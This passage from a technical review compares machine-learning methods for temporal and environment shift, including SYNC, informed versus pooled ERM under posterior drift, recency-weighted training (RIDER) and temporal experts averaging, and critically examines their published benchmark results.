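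SYNC averaged 73.1% accuracy over the seven datasets, 9.2 points above ERM, 10.3 above CORAL and 11.0 above IRM. The table shows these leads for each dataset.

| Data | SYNC | Lead over ERM | Lead over IRM | Lead over CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (simulated) | 84.7 | 34.8 | 33.4 | 30.8 |
| Sine (simulated) | 76.1 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 24.5 |
| Rotated digits | 50.8 | 7.2 | 11.8 | 6.3 |
| Portraits | 90.8 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
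| Traffic-camera images | 72.2 | 5.9 | 11.6 | 6.5 |
| Electricity supply | 71.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| News articles | 65.6 | −0.3 | 1.1 | −0.2 |

Most of SYNC's average lead over ERM comes from the simulated and artificially rotated data, which have a regular trend by design. On the other four datasets, its lead averages 2.3 points. Several of the other methods, including ERM, score higher than SYNC on the news articles, and one scores higher on the rotated digits, although He et al. write that SYNC beats the other methods on every benchmark.

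The case for SYNC is stronger in the worst test periods, where its accuracy averaged 63.4%, compared with 51.9% for ERM and 58.1% for the best other method. Another method that models change over time, but does not separate causes from spurious factors, came within 1.2 points of SYNC's overall average accuracy. Learning the trend therefore seems to explain most of the average gain, while the causal losses may help more in bad periods.

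On the rotated digits, though, the sequence model without the other losses reached 44.1%, barely above ERM's 43.6%, and adding those losses raised it to 50.8%. The published comparison does not include the variation between runs, so the small differences are hard to judge.

SYNC needs the inputs from the new period and their place in the sequence, but not their labels. It relies on the learned pattern of change continuing.

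### When the best answer depends on the environment

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, ask how much a model can gain from information about a record's environment. They use "posterior drift" to mean concept drift between environments, and focus on cases where the most likely label for the same input changes with the environment. They compare pooled ERM, which learns a function of the input x alone, with informed ERM, which learns a function of x and a description m of the environment, such as which laboratory test a hospital was using.

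Their main theorem uses two quantities. The margin γ is the smallest gap in probability between the most likely label and the runner-up, over all inputs and descriptions. The disagreement rate ε is the chance that two descriptions, drawn independently for the same random input, have different most likely labels. Then

lowest error without m − lowest error with m ≥ γ·ε / 2.

To prove this, suppose a model that ignores m predicts label k for some input, and k is the best label for a share π of the descriptions. The model then makes the wrong choice for a share 1 − π. Two random descriptions both have k as their best label with probability π², so they disagree with probability at most 1 − π² = (1 + π)(1 − π) ≤ 2(1 − π). The model's share of wrong choices is therefore at least half the disagreement rate, and each wrong choice raises the chance of error by at least γ.

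For example, suppose that half of the patients with a positive troponin result were given an old test and half a new one, and that 90% of those given the old test and 30% of those given the new one have had a heart attack. The margin is 0.4, the smaller of the two gaps, and the disagreement rate is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 10 percentage points. The actual gain is 20 points, because a model that is given the test type is wrong for 20% of patients, whereas the best single answer, "heart attack", is wrong for 40%.

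The bound covers every predictor that uses only the input, including those trained with IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO. These objectives use environment labels in training, but the trained models predict without them.

Conversely, if one classifier is best in every environment, a description of the environment cannot lower the best achievable error. Zhu and colleagues think this explains why pooled ERM is so hard to beat on image benchmarks, where a dog is labeled "dog" in both photographs and sketches.

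Both results concern errors in the chosen label, not in the predicted risk. In the earlier pneumonia example, patients with a cough had a 0.8% chance of pneumonia in one period and about 30% in another. The most likely label is "no pneumonia" in both periods, so knowing the period doesn't reduce label errors. But a hospital that acts on any risk above 10% would act only in the higher-risk period.

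A description can also help when the same classifier is best in every environment but the model is too simple to represent it. Suppose the label changes from negative to positive at x = 1 in an environment where x runs from 0 to 2, and at x = 5 in another where x runs from 4 to 6. A flexible classifier can learn both thresholds from x alone, but a linear one can learn only one threshold unless it also receives the description m.

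Zhu and colleagues saw a similar effect on PACS, an image dataset with four styles. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks and added a short description of the style. With one family of networks, adding the description raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% for a small network but only from 96.1% to 96.3% for a large one.

### Why the annotator gap is so large

Their most striking result comes from a task in which people rated the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale. Each annotator is an environment, and m is a demographic profile. The training data contain 59,235 labelled sentences from 1,481 annotators, with four or five people rating each sentence. The test sentences come from blog posts about age. Every method in the table fine-tuned the language model BERT.

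| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| IRM | 48.1% |
| CORAL | 48.4% |
| GroupDRO | 49.1% |
| Pooled ERM | 49.1% |
| Separate classifiers, weighted by profile | 54.2% |
| Learned annotator representations | 64.6% |
| Informed ERM | 90.5% |

Some gap is inevitable, because no single answer can match all the annotators when they disagree. For one sentence about old people's appearance, two annotators chose "very positive", two chose "somewhat positive" and one chose "very negative", so a model that ignores the annotator can match at most two of the five.

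But disagreement alone does not explain a 41-point gap. Zhu and colleagues put the disagreement rate at about 40%. If this means that two people rating the same sentence differ 40% of the time, always giving the most common label would be right at least 60% of the time. Pooled ERM falls well short of that, so it must also be making errors about the sentences themselves. A profile of the annotator should not help much with these errors, yet the informed model was almost always right.

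One possible reason is that the profiles nearly identify individuals. Each has 12 fields, including age, race, income, education, politics and the place where the person grew up. Few people in a group of 1,481 are likely to match on all of them. If the same people appear in the training and test data, the network can use a profile to recognize a person and apply what it learned about that person's habits. Zhu and colleagues describe the test reviewers in their next experiment as unseen, but they do not say this about the annotators.

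Recognizing people cannot be the whole explanation either, because the older method that learns a representation of each annotator reached only 64.6%. Another clue comes from tests where the researchers froze the language model and trained only a small classifier on its features. Adding the profile raised accuracy by less than one point with a linear classifier, but with a small neural network it raised accuracy from 55.1% to 78.5% on one set of features and from 53.9% to 83.4% on another.

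A linear classifier can learn that some annotators give higher ratings in general, but not that they react differently to particular sentences. The gain therefore comes almost entirely from combinations of person and sentence. People with different backgrounds may read the same sentence differently, as the theory describes. The network may also have memorized patterns specific to these annotators. Testing on new people and new sentences together would help separate the two explanations.

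The second experiment is closer to such a test. The models predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews by 1,334 people absent from training, and m consisted of 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. Informed ERM had an accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 72.2% for pooled ERM, whose standard deviation was 1.1 points. For the reviewer at the 10th percentile, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. This gain of about one point is probably a better guide to how much a rough description of a new environment can improve accuracy.

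### The next year is not a random draw

Informed ERM needs a description of the new environment or some unlabelled examples from it, but no labels. The year is an easy description to obtain and can be added as an input, but it may not give a similar gain.

The theory does not support using the year as an input when the model will be applied to future dates. It assumes that training and test environments are drawn independently from the same distribution, so that the environment descriptions seen in training are typical of those seen in use. Future dates violate this assumption. A model trained on 2008–2016, for example, has never seen the year 2018. The best predictor that knows the year may be far better than the best one that does not, but past data cannot show what that predictor is for 2018. A network's predictions for an unseen year depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

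Descriptions that recur, such as the month, are much safer. A hospital could also record which troponin test or version of the diagnosis codes it used. Once the training data contain enough patients from before and after a switch, the model can learn a different rule for each test or version and apply the right one even while both are in use. It would still have no rule for the next test the hospital adopts.

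### Weighting data by recency

A more modest way to use dates is to keep ordinary training but count recent records more heavily. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, work out how much more. Their method, RIDER, minimizes

Σ_k β_k · R_k(θ),

where R_k is the average loss in the k-th most recent period and the weights β_k are non-negative and sum to 1. Pooling and training on the latest period alone are both special cases.

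The best weights depend on how the distribution changes. Jeong and colleagues assume that each period's distribution is a random distortion of a common parent distribution. They divide the range of possible records into many small cells and multiply each cell's probability by a random factor W with mean 1. The factors are independent between cells but can be correlated over time. This represents many small, unpredictable changes that affect both inputs and labels.

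Under this model, the expected excess loss in the next period is proportional to

E[(W_next − Σ_k β_k·W_k)²] + Σ_k β_k²·r_k.

The first term measures how poorly the weighted past matches the next period. The second measures sampling noise, and r_k is larger for periods with fewer records. Recent periods usually resemble the future more closely, but using only a few of them leaves less data to learn from.

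Suppose a hospital has two past periods of equal size, W has variance 1, and the correlation between neighbouring periods is 0.8 and falls geometrically as periods get further apart. With unlimited records, the best weights are 90% on the latest period and 10% on the earlier one. If the noise r is 0.2 for both periods, the best weights are 70% and 30%. As the noise grows, the weights approach 50% each, which is equivalent to pooling the periods.

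The earlier period keeps some weight even with unlimited data because, under the model, part of each change tends to reverse. Other correlation patterns give weights that decay exponentially with age, a common rule of thumb in finance.

This shift model has no lasting trend. Jeong and colleagues intend it for the shift that remains after a forecaster has accounted for predictable trends and seasonal patterns.

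The forecaster can choose the weights by cross-validation from a family that mixes equal weights, extra weight on the latest period and exponential decay. Alternatively, the forecaster can pick summary statistics, such as the average of each input, and find the weights on past periods that best predicted those statistics in the next period. Statistics computed only from inputs cannot reveal changes in how the label depends on the inputs.

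Jeong and colleagues applied the first approach to the yearbook portraits. They kept the features of networks that the Wild-Time researchers had trained and retrained the final layer with recency weights. The table shows accuracy on later portraits, with standard deviations over three networks in brackets.

| Original training | Before | After recency weighting |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.9 (3.5) | 84.0 (0.8) |
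| IRM | 78.0 (3.4) | 80.2 (0.7) |
| CORAL | 75.8 (1.2) | 81.3 (1.2) |
| GroupDRO | 76.4 (3.7) | 76.2 (2.0) |

Reweighting improved every method except GroupDRO, and ERM still outperformed IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO. The comparison did not include a final layer retrained with equal weights, so some of the gain may come from retraining rather than reweighting. It also covered only one dataset, because the networks for the other tasks were unavailable, incompatible or needed too many resources to process.

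RIDER, the second approach, predicted the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices between 2006 and 2012, using a linear model refitted every week. Its errors were clearly lower than those from pooling the data or using only the latest ten weeks, but about level with those from exponential weighting, which is standard practice. The weights it estimated also looked much like exponential weights. The theory therefore helps explain why exponential weighting works, and a forecaster could reasonably start with that method.

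Recency weighting needs a continuing supply of labelled records and regular refitting. In the hospital task of predicting death within a week, labels arrive quickly. If the task were instead to predict death within 90 days of discharge, the most recent and relevant three months of labelled data would always be missing.

### Averaging models from different periods

Temporal experts averaging, the method that Liu and colleagues tested against IRM and CORAL, weights past models instead of past records. It first trains an ERM model on all periods, then fine-tunes it on one period at a time, from newest to oldest, while limiting how far the parameters can move. This produces one "expert" for each period.

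The method next finds the main directions in which the experts' parameters differ, forecasts where the future period will lie along them, and averages the experts, giving more weight to those closest to the forecast. This is more cautious than the parameter extrapolation that failed in Madaan and colleagues' tests. Because the final model is always an average of the experts, a poor forecast can give too much weight to the wrong experts but cannot move the parameters outside the experts' range.

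Across seven datasets, the method averaged 75.8% accuracy on future periods, compared with 72.7% for ERM, 69.2% for IRM and 68.1% for CORAL. It beat ERM on every dataset and took only about a third more computing time.

Much of the gain does not depend on the forecast. The expert for the newest period averaged 74.1% on its own, and an equally weighted average of all the experts reached 74.6%. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the training periods, accuracy on the portraits fell only from 96.0% to 95.5%, still far above ERM's 88.5%. On the satellite images it fell from 62.5% to 60.9%, which removed more than half of the lead over ERM.

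At deployment, temporal experts averaging needs only the prediction date, with no new records or retraining. This makes it attractive where labels are slow or expensive to obtain, but it assumes smooth change, and Liu and colleagues do not guarantee its performance after an abrupt shift.
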